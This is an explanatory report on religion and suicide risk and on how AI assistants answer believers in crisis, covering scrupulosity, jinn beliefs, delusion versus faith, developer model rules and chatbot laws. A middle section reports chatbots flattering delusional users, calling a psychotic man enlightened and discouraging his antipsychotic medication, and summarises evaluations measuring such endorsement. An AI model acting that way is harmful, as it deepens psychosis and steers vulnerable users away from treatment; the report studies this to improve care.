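Religious struggle is distress about faith itself, such as feeling that God is punishing you or has abandoned you. In van den Brink and colleagues' table, religious struggle, along with an unresolved search for meaning, had the strongest link with suicidality. Religious struggle is also linked to poorer mental health in less religious countries. Zwingmann (2025), in *Religiosity, Spirituality and Mental Health*, describes an earlier meta-analysis from German-speaking countries in which religion as a whole had almost no correlation with mental health (0.03), but its negative forms, such as an image of a punishing God, had a correlation of −0.20.

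Guilt seems particularly dangerous. Exline and colleagues (2000) studied 200 students and 54 psychotherapy patients and found that suicidality was associated with religious fear and guilt, especially the belief that one had committed an unforgivable sin. Depression makes people feel guilty about many things, so this belief may partly be a symptom. It is still dangerous in a crisis, because someone who thinks they deserve to suffer may see no point in asking for help.

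Shame can have the same effect. *Co-developing suicide prevention guidelines for Pakistan* (Kiran, Colucci and colleagues, 2025) describes families' fear for their honour as a major barrier to seeking help there. In *Indonesian Stakeholders' Perspectives on Warning Signs and Beliefs about Suicide*, participants reported a belief that it is more honourable to die than to burden others. Some also thought suicide was fated, so nobody could prevent it. A helper who praised a user's sense of duty to their family could unintentionally reinforce the first belief.

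Hope of an afterlife comforts many bereaved people, but it can make death seem attractive to someone who is suicidal. *The Role of Spirituality and Religiosity in the Maintenance and Recovery of Psychosis* cites interviews in which people with psychosis who had attempted suicide spoke of wanting to be with God and being cut off from their religious community. Others in the same research said their faith's condemnation of suicide, or a renewed sense of meaning, had helped them. "You'll see her again one day" is a common condolence, but a helper should not offer it to a widower who has just said he wants to join his wife.

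A congregation can support its members, but it can also put LGBTQ+ members in danger by rejecting them. *Associations Among Religiosity, Religious Rejection, Mental Health, and Suicidal Ideation* reports a survey of about 150 transgender and gender-nonconforming adults. Religious rejection had a small link with suicidal thoughts (standardised coefficient 0.16), while religiosity by itself had no significant link.

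Kim, Lefevor and colleagues (2026), in *Is Religious Coping a Protective Factor, and for Whom?*, surveyed 369 LGBTQ+ adults who had been members of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, which discourages same-sex relationships. Overall, turning to God for support strengthened the link between loneliness and suicide attempts, the opposite of what they expected. This was especially true among White and transgender participants, but the link weakened among people of colour and the non-religious. Only 134 people completed the second survey, and about 7% reported an attempt in the past year, so the result depends on roughly ten people who reported one. That is too few to conclude that prayer will hurt a lonely gay believer, but the result is a reason not to assume that it will comfort them.

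### Should a helper say that faith forbids suicide?

Suppose a woman who has mentioned that she is Catholic tells an assistant she wants to die. A practising Catholic almost certainly knows that her church forbids suicide, so reminding her would give her no new reason to live. Patients with moral objections to suicide tend to be less suicidal, but the studies that found this measured beliefs the patients already held. They didn't test what happens when someone else tells a patient that suicide is a sin, and no published trial appears to have done so.

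Telling her that her thoughts lead to a grave sin could also do harm. If she already thinks she is beyond forgiveness, it may confirm that belief. She may also conclude that the helper is judging her and say less. *Suicide and religion*, an article in a psychiatry journal, notes that religious condemnation has brought harsh treatment and shame on suicidal people and their families, although many have also thought it helps explain why believers are less likely to kill themselves. Most of the adolescents in the Pakistani trial of YCMAP had told nobody before they harmed themselves. The researchers didn't ask whether condemnation was the reason, but where a society condemns suicide, people who start to tell someone for the first time are easily put off.

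Expert advice on whether to discuss the morality of suicide with a person at risk varies somewhat by region. Jorm, Ross and Colucci (2018), in *Cross-cultural generalizability of suicide first aid actions*, compared eight expert panels that had rated advice for members of the public. Panels from English-speaking countries were more likely to say that a helper should not discuss whether suicide is right or wrong. The other panels, except the Japanese one, were more open to talking people out of suicide. When Colucci, Kelly and colleagues (2010) developed guidelines for the Philippines, panel members proposed that helpers refer to the person's religious beliefs.

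The panels from India, the Philippines and Sri Lanka all agreed that helpers should talk about suicide without negative judgement, discuss the person's reasons to live, and not argue with the person about their suicidal thoughts. Australian guidelines for helping Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, in *Re-development of mental health first aid guidelines*, similarly advise encouraging the person to talk about their reasons for dying and for living. These are the opinions of experienced people, not evidence from trials, but they fit with what is known about guilt and concealment.

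The answer depends on who brings up the prohibition. If the woman says, "My faith is the only thing stopping me," the assistant can treat it as her reason for living and ask what about her faith holds her back. She might talk about a promise to God or a priest who once helped her. If she hasn't mentioned the prohibition, the assistant can ask what has kept her going. If she says she has sinned just by having these thoughts, it should not agree or repeat the rule. It could say that many people have such thoughts when in great pain, and ask whether she knows a priest she would feel safe talking to.

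A helper should be equally careful about arguing away the prohibition on suicide. The Catholic catechism says that severe mental distress can lessen a person's responsibility for suicide, and that people should not despair of the salvation of those who die this way. This may console a bereaved mother, but if a suicidal man asks whether God would forgive him, a confident yes might remove something that is keeping him alive. Telling him no might convince him he is already lost. The assistant can leave the doctrinal question open and ask what made him wonder about it tonight.

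### When following the belief does harm

Sometimes a user asks for something that fits their beliefs but would make them worse. For example, a man with scrupulosity, a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) that centres on fear of sin, may have a blasphemous thought while praying and ask an assistant whether it was a sin. The assistant tells him that it wasn't, and he feels better for a few minutes. Then he wonders whether he described the thought accurately, so he asks again. With each answer, he becomes more convinced that he can't bear the doubt without reassurance, so the doubt returns sooner. A priest would eventually notice the pattern or need to sleep, but an assistant can answer him 200 times in a night.

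OCD is itself also a serious risk. Fernández de la Cruz and colleagues (2017) studied 36,788 Swedish patients with OCD and found that their odds of dying by suicide were nearly ten times those of the general population. In the main psychological treatment, people face what they fear without carrying out the ritual that relieves the fear. In a trial by Foa and colleagues (2005), 62% of patients given this treatment responded, compared with 8% of those given a placebo pill.

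Devout patients may worry that such treatment will make them sin. Huppert and Siev (2010) recommend working with clergy and having the patient face the possibility of having sinned, without breaking religious law. For example, a Jewish patient might pray once, without repeating the words he fears he mispronounced. Catholic advisers have long told scrupulous people to choose one confessor and follow his guidance. An assistant could similarly answer the user's question once, kindly point out that it keeps coming back, and suggest a therapist who treats OCD. It should still ask about suicide if the user seems to be in despair.

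Efforts to change sexual orientation, which include prayer, counselling and group programmes, are more contested. Blosnich and colleagues (2020) surveyed 1,518 American adults from sexual minorities, 7% of whom had been through such efforts, mostly with a religious leader. Those who had been through them had nearly twice the odds of ever having considered suicide, even after the study adjusted for childhood abuse and other adversity. Green and colleagues (2020) found that LGBTQ young people who had been through such efforts were more than twice as likely to report a suicide attempt.

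Sullins (2022), a sociologist and Catholic priest, reanalysed Blosnich's data and argued that much of the suicidality came before the change efforts. Blosnich and colleagues replied that the survey's dates can't establish which came first. Jones and Yarhouse (2011), two Christian psychologists, followed people in religious change programmes for six to seven years and found no average increase in distress. But about a third of participants had dropped out, and those doing badly may have been more likely to leave. It is uncertain how much of the link between change efforts and suicidality is causal. The case against recommending these efforts is still strong, because a task force of the American Psychological Association (2009) found no sound evidence that they work, and some people have reported being harmed.

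Yarhouse and Warren Throckmorton, also a Christian psychologist, developed a different framework, in which therapists help clients decide how to live with their faith and their same-sex attractions without trying to change the attractions. A suicidal teenager who asks an assistant for prayers to make him straight may need this kind of reply. The assistant can decline to suggest a change programme without telling him to give up his religion, since all his friends may belong to it. It also shouldn't send him to his pastor without finding out how the pastor would react.

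The last case is advice to replace treatment with prayer. Clergy are often the first people believers turn to. Wang and colleagues (2003) found that a quarter of Americans who had ever sought treatment for a mental disorder had gone to clergy, and that most people who consulted clergy saw no doctor or mental health professional. A good minister can offer company and persuade someone to see a doctor. But when Stanford (2007), a Christian neuroscientist, surveyed 293 Christians who had approached their church about mental illness, about 30% described a bad experience, such as being told that demons or their own sin had caused the illness. He recruited them online, so the share in ordinary congregations could be lower.

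Ofori-Atta and colleagues (2018) tested whether medication helps people who are already receiving prayer, in a trial at a prayer camp in Ghana where people with serious mental illness lived. All 139 participants continued with the camp's prayers, and the researchers also offered psychiatric medication to a randomly chosen half. Symptoms ended up 0.48 standard deviations lower in the group offered medication. The camp's leaders agreed to the trial, so accepting medicine did not require them to give up their faith. But staff kept patients in chains for about the same length of time in both groups, which shows that a religious setting can be dangerous even when it cooperates with doctors.

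Stanford and many other religious clinicians encourage believers to use both prayer and treatment. If a user wants to stop an antidepressant because a healer has prayed over her, an assistant can likewise welcome the prayer and urge her to speak to her doctor before changing the medicine, since stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms or a relapse.

### People without a religion

Religious comfort can harm non-religious people who didn't ask for it. "God never gives you more than you can handle" may make an atheist feel unheard, and it may remind someone who left a strict church of what they escaped. There is little direct research on how suicidal non-believers react to such remarks. In a survey of 456 American primary care patients by MacLean and colleagues (2003), only 19% wanted their doctor to pray with them at a routine visit, and 50% did if they were dying. Since many patients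 in a fairly religious country don't want their doctor to pray with them, an assistant should not offer prayer to a stranger in crisis who hasn't asked for it.

Most of the reasons for living that Linehan lists don't require a religion. A non-believer may stay alive because they have a child, because they promised a friend, or because they have got through earlier crises. Some also have moral objections to suicide, such as not wanting to pass their pain on to the people who would learn of their death. A helper should let the person raise that last reason first, because someone who already feels like a burden may hear it as an accusation.

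Meaning may also protect people outside religion. Kleiman and Beaver (2013) followed university students for about two months and found that those who felt their lives had meaning at the start had fewer suicidal thoughts later. Van den Brink and colleagues found one treatment study, which tested logotherapy, a talking therapy that helps people find meaning in their lives. It reported less depression, hopelessness and suicidal thinking among depressed patients. But van den Brink and colleagues also found that searching for meaning without finding it was associated with more suicidality. Discussing the meaning of life during a crisis is therefore unlikely to help an atheist who says that nothing matters. It would probably be better to ask what he last did that felt worth doing, or who would notice if he didn't turn up tomorrow and whether he could call that person tonight.

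## How should an assistant respond when faith and delusion are hard to tell apart?

Some believers in crisis feel that God has gone silent, while others feel that God is speaking to them directly. Suppose a woman tells an assistant that God has spoken to her every night this week and has a task for her. She may be having an important religious experience, or she may be developing psychosis. She may stop talking to the assistant if it treats her faith as an illness, but adapting to a delusion as though it were faith may make her worse.

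### How psychiatrists draw the line

DSM-5 defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence", which on its own would cover many religious beliefs. According to *I was trying to save the world*, a study of Western Buddhist meditators, the revised edition also considers whether people from the same culture would find the belief understandable, which excludes articles of religious faith.

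In Islam, jinn are unseen beings with free will, and many Muslims believe that they can harm or possess people. Believing in jinn is therefore not a delusion. But a man who says that a jinn is inside him may still be ill, and his neighbours may think so even if they all believe in jinn. *The Shaman and Schizophrenia, Revisited* (Luhrmann, Dulin and Dzokoto, 2023) describes how the anthropologist Jane Murphy found this distinction in a Yupik village on the Bering Sea and among Yoruba farmers. Some people in both places talked with spirits, and both had a separate word for people whom everyone considered mad. One villager told her that a shaman who is healing is "out of his mind, but he is not crazy".

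Blaming jinn for one's troubles is also poor evidence of psychosis. Lim, Hoek and colleagues (2018), in *The Attribution of Mental Health Problems to Jinn*, interviewed 47 Muslim patients at a Dutch outpatient clinic. Of these, 37 believed in jinn and 21 said that jinn had or might have caused their symptoms. Yet only 8% of the 47 had schizophrenia or a related disorder, and most had depression or another mood disorder. The researchers sought patients whose records mentioned jinn, magic or the evil eye, so such beliefs are probably less common among Muslim patients in general. On the other hand, more than half of those eligible didn't take part, some because they feared what might happen if they talked about jinn.

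Hearing a voice isn't enough to tell delusion from faith either. *The impact of religiosity, anxiety and depression on proneness to auditory hallucinations* cites estimates that 10% to 25% of people have at least once heard something that wasn't there. *Voice-Hearing Across The Continuum* cites a study of 111 people who heard voices but had no psychiatric illness. Their voices were less frequent, less negative and easier to control than those of patients with psychosis.

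Clinicians therefore look less at what someone believes than at how the belief arose and what it is doing to their life. For the woman who hears God, they might ask questions like these:

| Question | Closer to ordinary faith | More worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Is this new? | She has prayed and listened this way for years | It began last week and is getting stronger |
| How does it feel? | The voice comforts her | The voice says she deserves to suffer |
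| How is her daily life? | She sleeps, works and sees friends | She has hardly slept and can think of nothing else |
| What do fellow believers think? | They recognise the experience | They are frightened for her, or she avoids them |
| Does the voice tell her to do anything? | Forgive her sister | Hurt herself or someone else |

Any of these signs can mislead. *Spiritually significant hallucinations* (Cullinan, Woods and colleagues, 2024) describes a fictional teacher who hears voices about the end of the world. Her priest supports her and her students like her, but her colleagues worry because she has started teaching her prophecies in class. Agreement from one other person is also weaker evidence than agreement from a community, because two frightened people in one house can easily convince each other. In *Jinn Possession; a Case Report Exploring Symptom Formation in Trans-Cultural Psychiatry*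 (Edgerley-Harris, Arbabi and Tirbhowan, 2025), an Afghan refugee believed that jinn haunted his new home, and his wife described similar events.

Cullinan and her co-authors reject a checklist because a doctor ticking boxes may stop listening. With the patient's consent, they would ask family or a spiritual leader whether the belief has changed quickly and whether it fits the community. *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs* adds two signs from the psychiatrist Andrew Sims, which are whether the person has other psychotic symptoms, such as disordered thinking, and whether their life afterwards looks enriched or looks like the course of an illness. An assistant has to respond before the second sign can appear.

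### How a chatbot can feed a delusion

When a chatbot makes a delusion worse, it usually does so gradually. The user offers an unusual idea, and the model accepts it, perhaps because its training rewarded agreeable answers. It then adds details the user hadn't thought of. The user comes back with a bolder version, and the model builds on what they have both said. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) notes that delusion-like beliefs are fairly common, and that the ones needing treatment preoccupy and distress people more and are held more firmly. A chatbot that will discuss a belief at any hour could increase both the preoccupation and the conviction, and so might help turn a harmless belief into an illness.

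*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a British man in his 30s who had taken several drugs, including psilocybin (the active ingredient of "magic mushrooms"), and then slept about five hours in six nights. He thought he was having a spiritual awakening, and ChatGPT (GPT-4o) agreed, telling him he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked what mania was, it answered that people with mania usually lack insight, whereas he was checking in and wanting care. It thus treated his question as a sign that he was well. It also discouraged him from taking his prescribed antipsychotic, and he refused the drug, citing a chatbot's advice.

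The chatbot also gave him some sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of his illness, but the chatbot did give him religious reasons to distrust his doctors while he was psychotic.

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes another case, in which a 13-year-old girl asked a chatbot about past lives and ancestral practices, and its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She later arrived at hospital hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians. She also had a fever and wasn't sleeping at all, so doctors looked for a physical cause.

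Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm while using chatbots. One user came to see the chatbot as sacred and all-knowing. Another wrote as a prophet who would unite figures from several religions, and tried to found a church. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. Because everyone in the sample had suffered harm, we can't tell from the logs how often such flattery leads to delusions. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) points out that "AI psychosis" is not a recognised diagnosis and that nobody has established that chatbots cause it.

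### What tests of models have found

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 92% of more than 1,000 conversations involving psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI had chosen conversations that were likely to go wrong, so neither figure reflects ordinary use. It estimated that in real use the update led to 65% fewer replies that fell short of its standards.

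An automated grader produced the 92% by checking replies against OpenAI's own rules. When clinicians judged replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Some of this agreement would arise by chance, which a statistic called kappa corrects for:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each clinician approves of half the replies, two of them will agree 50% of the time by chance. Observed agreement of 74% then gives a kappa of 0.48, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If each approves of 80% of replies, chance agreement rises to 68% and kappa falls to 0.19. The 92% therefore shows that the model follows OpenAI's rules closely, but many clinicians might disagree about whether a particular reply was right.

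Researchers outside the company have since tested newer models in *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026). The study took 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions and harm, and had each model write the next reply at every point. A second model then judged whether the reply encouraged delusions, for example by endorsing an impossible belief or claiming to be conscious. GPT-4o did so in 50.3% of its scored replies and GPT-5.4 in 15.6%. Newer models weren't always better, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 64.1%. Models also did worse in longer conversations. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. These conversations were unusually bad, so the comparison between models is more informative than the rates.

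To isolate the effect of delusion, *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) simulated 4,200 conversations with six models and matched each delusional user with one who was equally distressed but not delusional. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 supported the delusion in fewer than 5% of replies, while three smaller open models did so in 53% to 61%. In the part of the conversation where users talked of harming themselves or others, OLMo-3-7B, one of the smaller models, directed non-delusional users to help in 37.2% of replies but delusional users in only 8.3%, although it recognised distress about equally well in both groups. Users with spiritual or messianic delusions received the most harmful replies.

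The same experiment suggests that adapting to a user's worldview is particularly dangerous when it means agreeing with a delusion. In delusional conversations, the more a model kept accepting the user's premises, the less often it suggested help (*r* = −0.44). In the other conversations, accepting premises went with slightly more suggestions of help. Sustained emotional validation went with fewer suggestions equally for delusional and non-delusional users, so comforting someone also carries some risk.

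A model can also recognise psychosis and still respond poorly. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 daily messages from a fictional man who slowly becomes psychotic. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, never treated him as possibly ill. GPT-5.1 Instant did so consistently from day 21 but never suggested that he take a break from using it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was treating him as ill by day 3, when his experiences were still mild, which the researchers considered premature. They ran the script only once with each model, so another run might have produced different results.

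That early reaction points to a gap in the other two tests, *DelusionEval* and *Lost in Delusion*. Neither scores whether a model mistakes an ordinary belief for a symptom. *DelusionEval*'s codebook excludes common religions from its definition of delusion, which keeps the judge from counting prayer as delusion but doesn't show whether the tested model would. A model could do very well on both tests by treating every mention of spirits as a warning sign. This could easily happen by accident. In *Lost in Delusion*, the most effective fix for the weaker models was to have them judge whether the user was delusional before planning a reply, but one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, wrongly flagged 62% of messages from users who were only distressed.

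### OpenAI's sample reply

OpenAI published an example of how it wants ChatGPT to respond to delusions. After a long conversation, a terrified user says that aircraft are targeting them, stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. ChatGPT acknowledges the user's fear, then says, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It offers breathing and grounding exercises, explains that stress can make normal things feel hostile, and suggests contacting a friend, a doctor or the 988 line. It ends by asking what feels most frightening.

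This reply is far better than agreeing about the aircraft, but it is long for someone in a panic. It also has no questions about whether the user has slept, is safe, or is having inserted thoughts that include commands.

The flat denial also goes further than most clinicians would. Aquilina, Nihalani and their co-authors summarise the clinical advice as acknowledging the person's distress without agreeing with the delusion or bluntly confronting it. Psychiatrists in acute care ask what the patient believes and how the belief affects them, and question it only cautiously, because the patient may become defensive and lose trust. Still, a clear denial might relieve a frightened person, and a vaguer answer can sound like agreement. A reviewer quoted in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) noticed GPT-5 redirecting a user and reinforcing the delusion in a single sentence. Few communities believe that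 aircraft insert thoughts, so in this case the denial contradicts only the user.

The words "or outside force" cause the problem. Many Muslims believe that jinn can whisper to people, and many Christians believe that the devil tempts them or that the Holy Spirit speaks to them. If the assistant gave the same sentence to a man who thinks a jinn is putting thoughts in his head, it would be denying part of his religion as well as his account of what is happening to him. His family and his imam would disagree with the assistant. He might reasonably decide that it doesn't understand his situation, and then ignore its advice to see a doctor.

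In one case an imam did tell such a man that he was mistaken, and it seemed to help. *Delusion of Jinn Possession in a Young Man With Schizophrenia* (Asif, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient who heard a jinn commanding him to harm himself. After 25 days in hospital with little improvement, he agreed to a video call with an imam. The imam didn't deny that jinn exist or can possess people, but he explained why this man showed no sign of possession. For example, the man's voice hadn't changed when he spoke as the jinn. The imam also recited the Qur'an. The patient still believed he was possessed, but he became calmer and worried less about the jinn, which he said now let him pray.

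The case is weak evidence that the imam's visit worked, because the patient was also taking new medication and was back in hospital the following year. But it does show how differently the same message can come across when it comes from someone inside the tradition. An assistant shouldn't imitate the imam, because it has no religious authority, and if it uses the traditional signs of possession to rule out a jinn, it could also use them to conclude that one is present.

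### A workable reply

Suppose a Muslim student writes at three in the morning, "A jinn keeps putting thoughts in my head. It won't let me sleep." The assistant can first respond to the fear by saying, "That sounds frightening, and you must be exhausted."

It should then stay neutral about the jinn. Repeating a user's own words is usually the safest way to adapt, but it can do harm here. The hospital team in Asif's case asked the patient, "Is the jinn still inside you?", meaning it as a respectful way to ask about his voices. They later concluded that the question had probably reinforced his delusion, and the imam advised them to stop using the word "jinn". The assistant could say, "I can't tell you what is causing these thoughts, but I can help you get through tonight," and then refer to "the thoughts". If the student asks directly whether it is a jinn, the assistant can repeat that it doesn't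 know and add that illness and lack of sleep can also cause such experiences.

The assistant should stay neutral only about the supernatural claim. If he says the thoughts prove his brother is an enemy, or that he no longer needs his medicine, the assistant should plainly disagree.

The assistant then asks, one or two questions at a time, whether the thoughts tell him to hurt himself or anyone else, whether he feels he might do it, and whether he is thinking about suicide. If he might act on a command, the assistant doesn't need to settle where the command comes from. It can ask him not to act on it and urge him to call emergency services and get away from anyone he might hurt.

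If there is no immediate danger, the assistant can ask how long he has gone without sleep, whether he has taken drugs and whether he has a fever or feels confused. Asif and colleagues found nine published cases in which patients with suspected jinn possession saw both a religious leader and psychiatric services. One patient, a woman with fever and confusion, had cerebral malaria and had not finished her antibiotics because she thought she was possessed. Someone with sudden confusion and a fever needs a doctor that day, whatever they believe about the cause.

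The assistant can then ask whom he trusts who understands his faith, and whether that person could sit with him tonight and go with him to a doctor. Asif's team recommends involving religious leaders only with the patient's consent and alongside psychiatric treatment. The choice of person matters. Joanna Barber, a co-author of *Spiritually significant hallucinations* who has had such experiences, went through repeated exorcisms. They helped for a while, but her troubles came back worse, and she left the church feeling blamed. Another of the nine patients, a girl of 15 whose in-laws were abusing her, saw a healer who accused her of faking, and the abuse got worse. So here too, before he contacts someone, the assistant should ask how that person is likely to react.

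If the conversation continues, the assistant shouldn't discuss the jinn's name, motives or powers, because chatbots elaborate delusions by discussing such details. It can decline to discuss them and still keep talking with him. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues warn in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that abrupt refusals may do harm, since people tend to do worse when therapy ends suddenly.

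Most people who mention a religious experience don't need to be asked about their mental health. If a woman says God told her to forgive her sister, and she seems well, asking about her sleep and whether she hears commands would be insulting. Those questions become appropriate when someone is frightened, has changed suddenly, is struggling to function or feels they are being told to do something dangerous.

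Like other adapted crisis replies, this one appears to be untested. It rests on clinical advice and individual cases. The clinicians in those cases could see the patient and, with permission, phone the family, but an assistant has only text. Morrin and colleagues note that two people can write much the same words in very different states of mind, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least. Some users will also take "I can't tell you what is causing this" as confirmation of their belief.

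Researchers could begin by writing pairs of test cases in which two users of the same religion describe the same voice in similar words, but only one has stopped sleeping and begun to hear commands. Clinicians and believers from that religion could then judge a model's replies together. A reply would fail if it encouraged the ill user's delusion or treated the healthy user as a patient.

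## What do AI assistants do now when a user reveals their beliefs or identity?

Leading AI developers publish rules for how their models should respond to a suicidal user, and two American states require companion chatbots to refer such users to crisis services. Both are fairly specific about safety but contain little about religion. In tests, mentioning an identity barely changes whether a model detects the danger or offers a crisis line, but it can change how the model explains the person's distress and which services it recommends.

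### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI revises this public document every few months. In the October 2025 version, every rule has a level of authority that determines who can change it.

| Level | Who can change the rule | Example relevant to a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Only OpenAI, by rewriting the document | Never encourage or enable self-harm |
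| System | OpenAI | Rules that differ by product or by the user's age |
| Developer | Businesses that build on the model | Give medical information without definitive medical advice |
| User | Businesses and users, by asking explicitly | Be supportive and offer crisis resources |
| Guideline | Anyone, even through context alone | Tone and style |

The root rule on self-harm also covers indirect hints, such as the thought that everyone would be better off if the user went away. It requires the model to advise anyone in imminent danger to seek help immediately. Neither a user who mentions a belief nor an operator can turn this rule off. For ChatGPT and its other consumer products, OpenAI adds that personalisation should never override anything above the guideline level.

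The rules for a supportive conversation are only at the user level. Under these rules, models should avoid judgement and not pretend to know what the user is going through. Crisis resources should ideally suit the user's location, the only personal trait mentioned in the rule on resources.

Suppose a church builds a support app on an OpenAI model. Under these rules, the church could instruct the model to discuss scripture and suggest pastoral care before counselling, but it couldn't stop the model from urging someone in imminent danger to get help. A user could also ask for a prayer, or ask the assistant to stop mentioning therapy, but the assistant would still bring up emergency help if the user's life seemed to be at risk.

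OpenAI's sample reply to a suicidal user doesn't ask whether they might act tonight, as a counsellor on the 988 crisis line would have to. The user says they have let everyone down and might kill themselves. The model sympathises, suggests contacting someone they trust, gives two American crisis numbers and praises their courage. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec's examples illustrate principles and aren't meant to be full, realistic conversations. A model trained on the Spec may therefore still ask about immediate risk, though this example doesn't show it how.

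The rule on delusions is harder to apply to religion. Under that rule, models should affirm what a user feels without affirming any "ungrounded belief" that might lead to distress. If a woman says God is punishing her, the model can affirm her pain, but the rule includes no test for whether her belief is ungrounded. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". Religious claims don't clearly fit that category either, because a model can't check them and many users take them for granted.

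The newest version of the Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that this version reorganises the rules around five values, including minimising harm and being faithful to what people intend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found the most serious prohibitions unchanged and the levels of authority essentially the same. The new text warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". That warning would apply to an assistant that decided for itself that a Muslim user wanted religious comfort.

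The update also has several pages on using context such as earlier conversations. According to Mowshowitz's summary, models should adapt to information about a user without overgeneralising, and should do so silently or naturally where possible. This is sensible for a user who always wants recipes in metric units. In a crisis, adapting silently makes a wrong guess harder to correct, because a user who has left the religion they once mentioned may never learn why the reply felt wrong.

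ChatGPT can carry warning signs from one conversation to another through what OpenAI calls safety summaries. These are short, factual notes that it keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious safety concerns. OpenAI distinguishes them from general personalisation, which is useful because an assistant may need to know that someone was suicidal last week without assuming anything about their faith.

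Age is the one trait for which OpenAI has written different crisis rules. OpenAI says its models should take extra care with teenagers who discuss self-harm or suicide, or who ask them to keep unsafe behaviour secret. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of these rules. Developers can therefore write crisis rules for particular groups, though the case for doing so is much stronger for teenagers than for members of a particular religion.

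Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on explaining its reasons than on listing rules, but it gives users some protections that operators can't remove. For example, Claude should always direct people to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk. Users can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, but only if there are no signs of risk. The church app would therefore work much the same way on Claude.

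Anthropic's constitution covers differences in belief in more detail than OpenAI's crisis rules do. Anthropic wants people of many traditions and worldviews to have reason to welcome Claude, which includes "helping people on their own terms" and being wary of flattening the world's diversity. Under the constitution, explaining what a religious teaching means to believers doesn't count as endorsing it, so Claude can talk with a Catholic about what confession means to her without claiming to be Catholic. These passages don't settle what Claude should do if she asks whether God will forgive her for wanting to die.

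Both documents describe the companies' aims. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of the present.

### Who agrees with the defaults

OpenAI has indirectly asked the public about its rules, the Model Spec. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec. On average, people's rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement one pair of replies at a time, random guessing would have scored 50%.

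The participants never read the Model Spec, so the 80% measures how often they agreed with one model's interpretation of it. They all had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. The largest disagreements were about politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The survey therefore can't show whether devout and secular people want different replies in a crisis.

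OpenAI tried two ways of turning the responses into new rules, one automated and one relying on a human researcher. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI also wrote that some cultural disagreements are too deep for any single default to satisfy everyone, and that future work could define several sets of defaults for different perspectives and value systems. If it does, it will have to decide whether the set a user chooses can affect a crisis response. Under the October 2025 rules, that set could change much of the response's tone and wording, but no part of the root rule on self-harm.

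### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Operators must have and publish a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and to refer users to a crisis service when they detect either.

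Neither New York's nor California's law makes an exception for belief, so a company couldn't skip the crisis referral because a user trusts only in prayer. But both laws leave some choice about where to send people. New York names the 988 line and crisis text lines and also allows "other appropriate crisis services", so a chatbot could mention a helpline for Muslims or veterans. A company would be safest offering it in addition to the general line. California has extra rules for users the company knows are minors, such as reminders to take a break, but they don't change the crisis referral.

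The laws require only a small part of what crisis guidelines recommend. A chatbot that only posted a phone number would probably satisfy the referral requirement, whether or not the user felt able to call. Companies also have a financial reason to be cautious, since Californians harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation and New York can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. California's wording might encourage some companies to avoid the subject of suicide altogether, which would make it harder for their chatbots to ask users about it.

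From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made in California. The reports can't include personal information about users, which protects their privacy but also prevents the state from learning whether chatbots refer Muslim or transgender users less often than others. It is unclear how far either law covers general assistants such as ChatGPT, which many people use for work and companionship.

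### One added sentence

The most direct evidence on how models treat different users comes from *CompAlssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which collected 1,307 real social media posts in English. In 1,154 of these, the writer expressed suicidal thoughts or had self-harmed. The other 153 came from people who were lonely or felt unloved but showed no sign of being suicidal. The study excluded posts that already mentioned the writer's religion, race, sexuality, gender identity, disability or immigration status.

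They then made 16 versions of each post. One had no added sentence, and the other 15 each began with a sentence such as "I'm Muslim" or "I'm Christian". Nine of these sentences gave an identity that the researchers classed as marginalised, four gave a majority identity, and two said only that the writer was a student or a teacher. The rest of the post stayed the same, so consistent differences between the replies should come from the added sentence.

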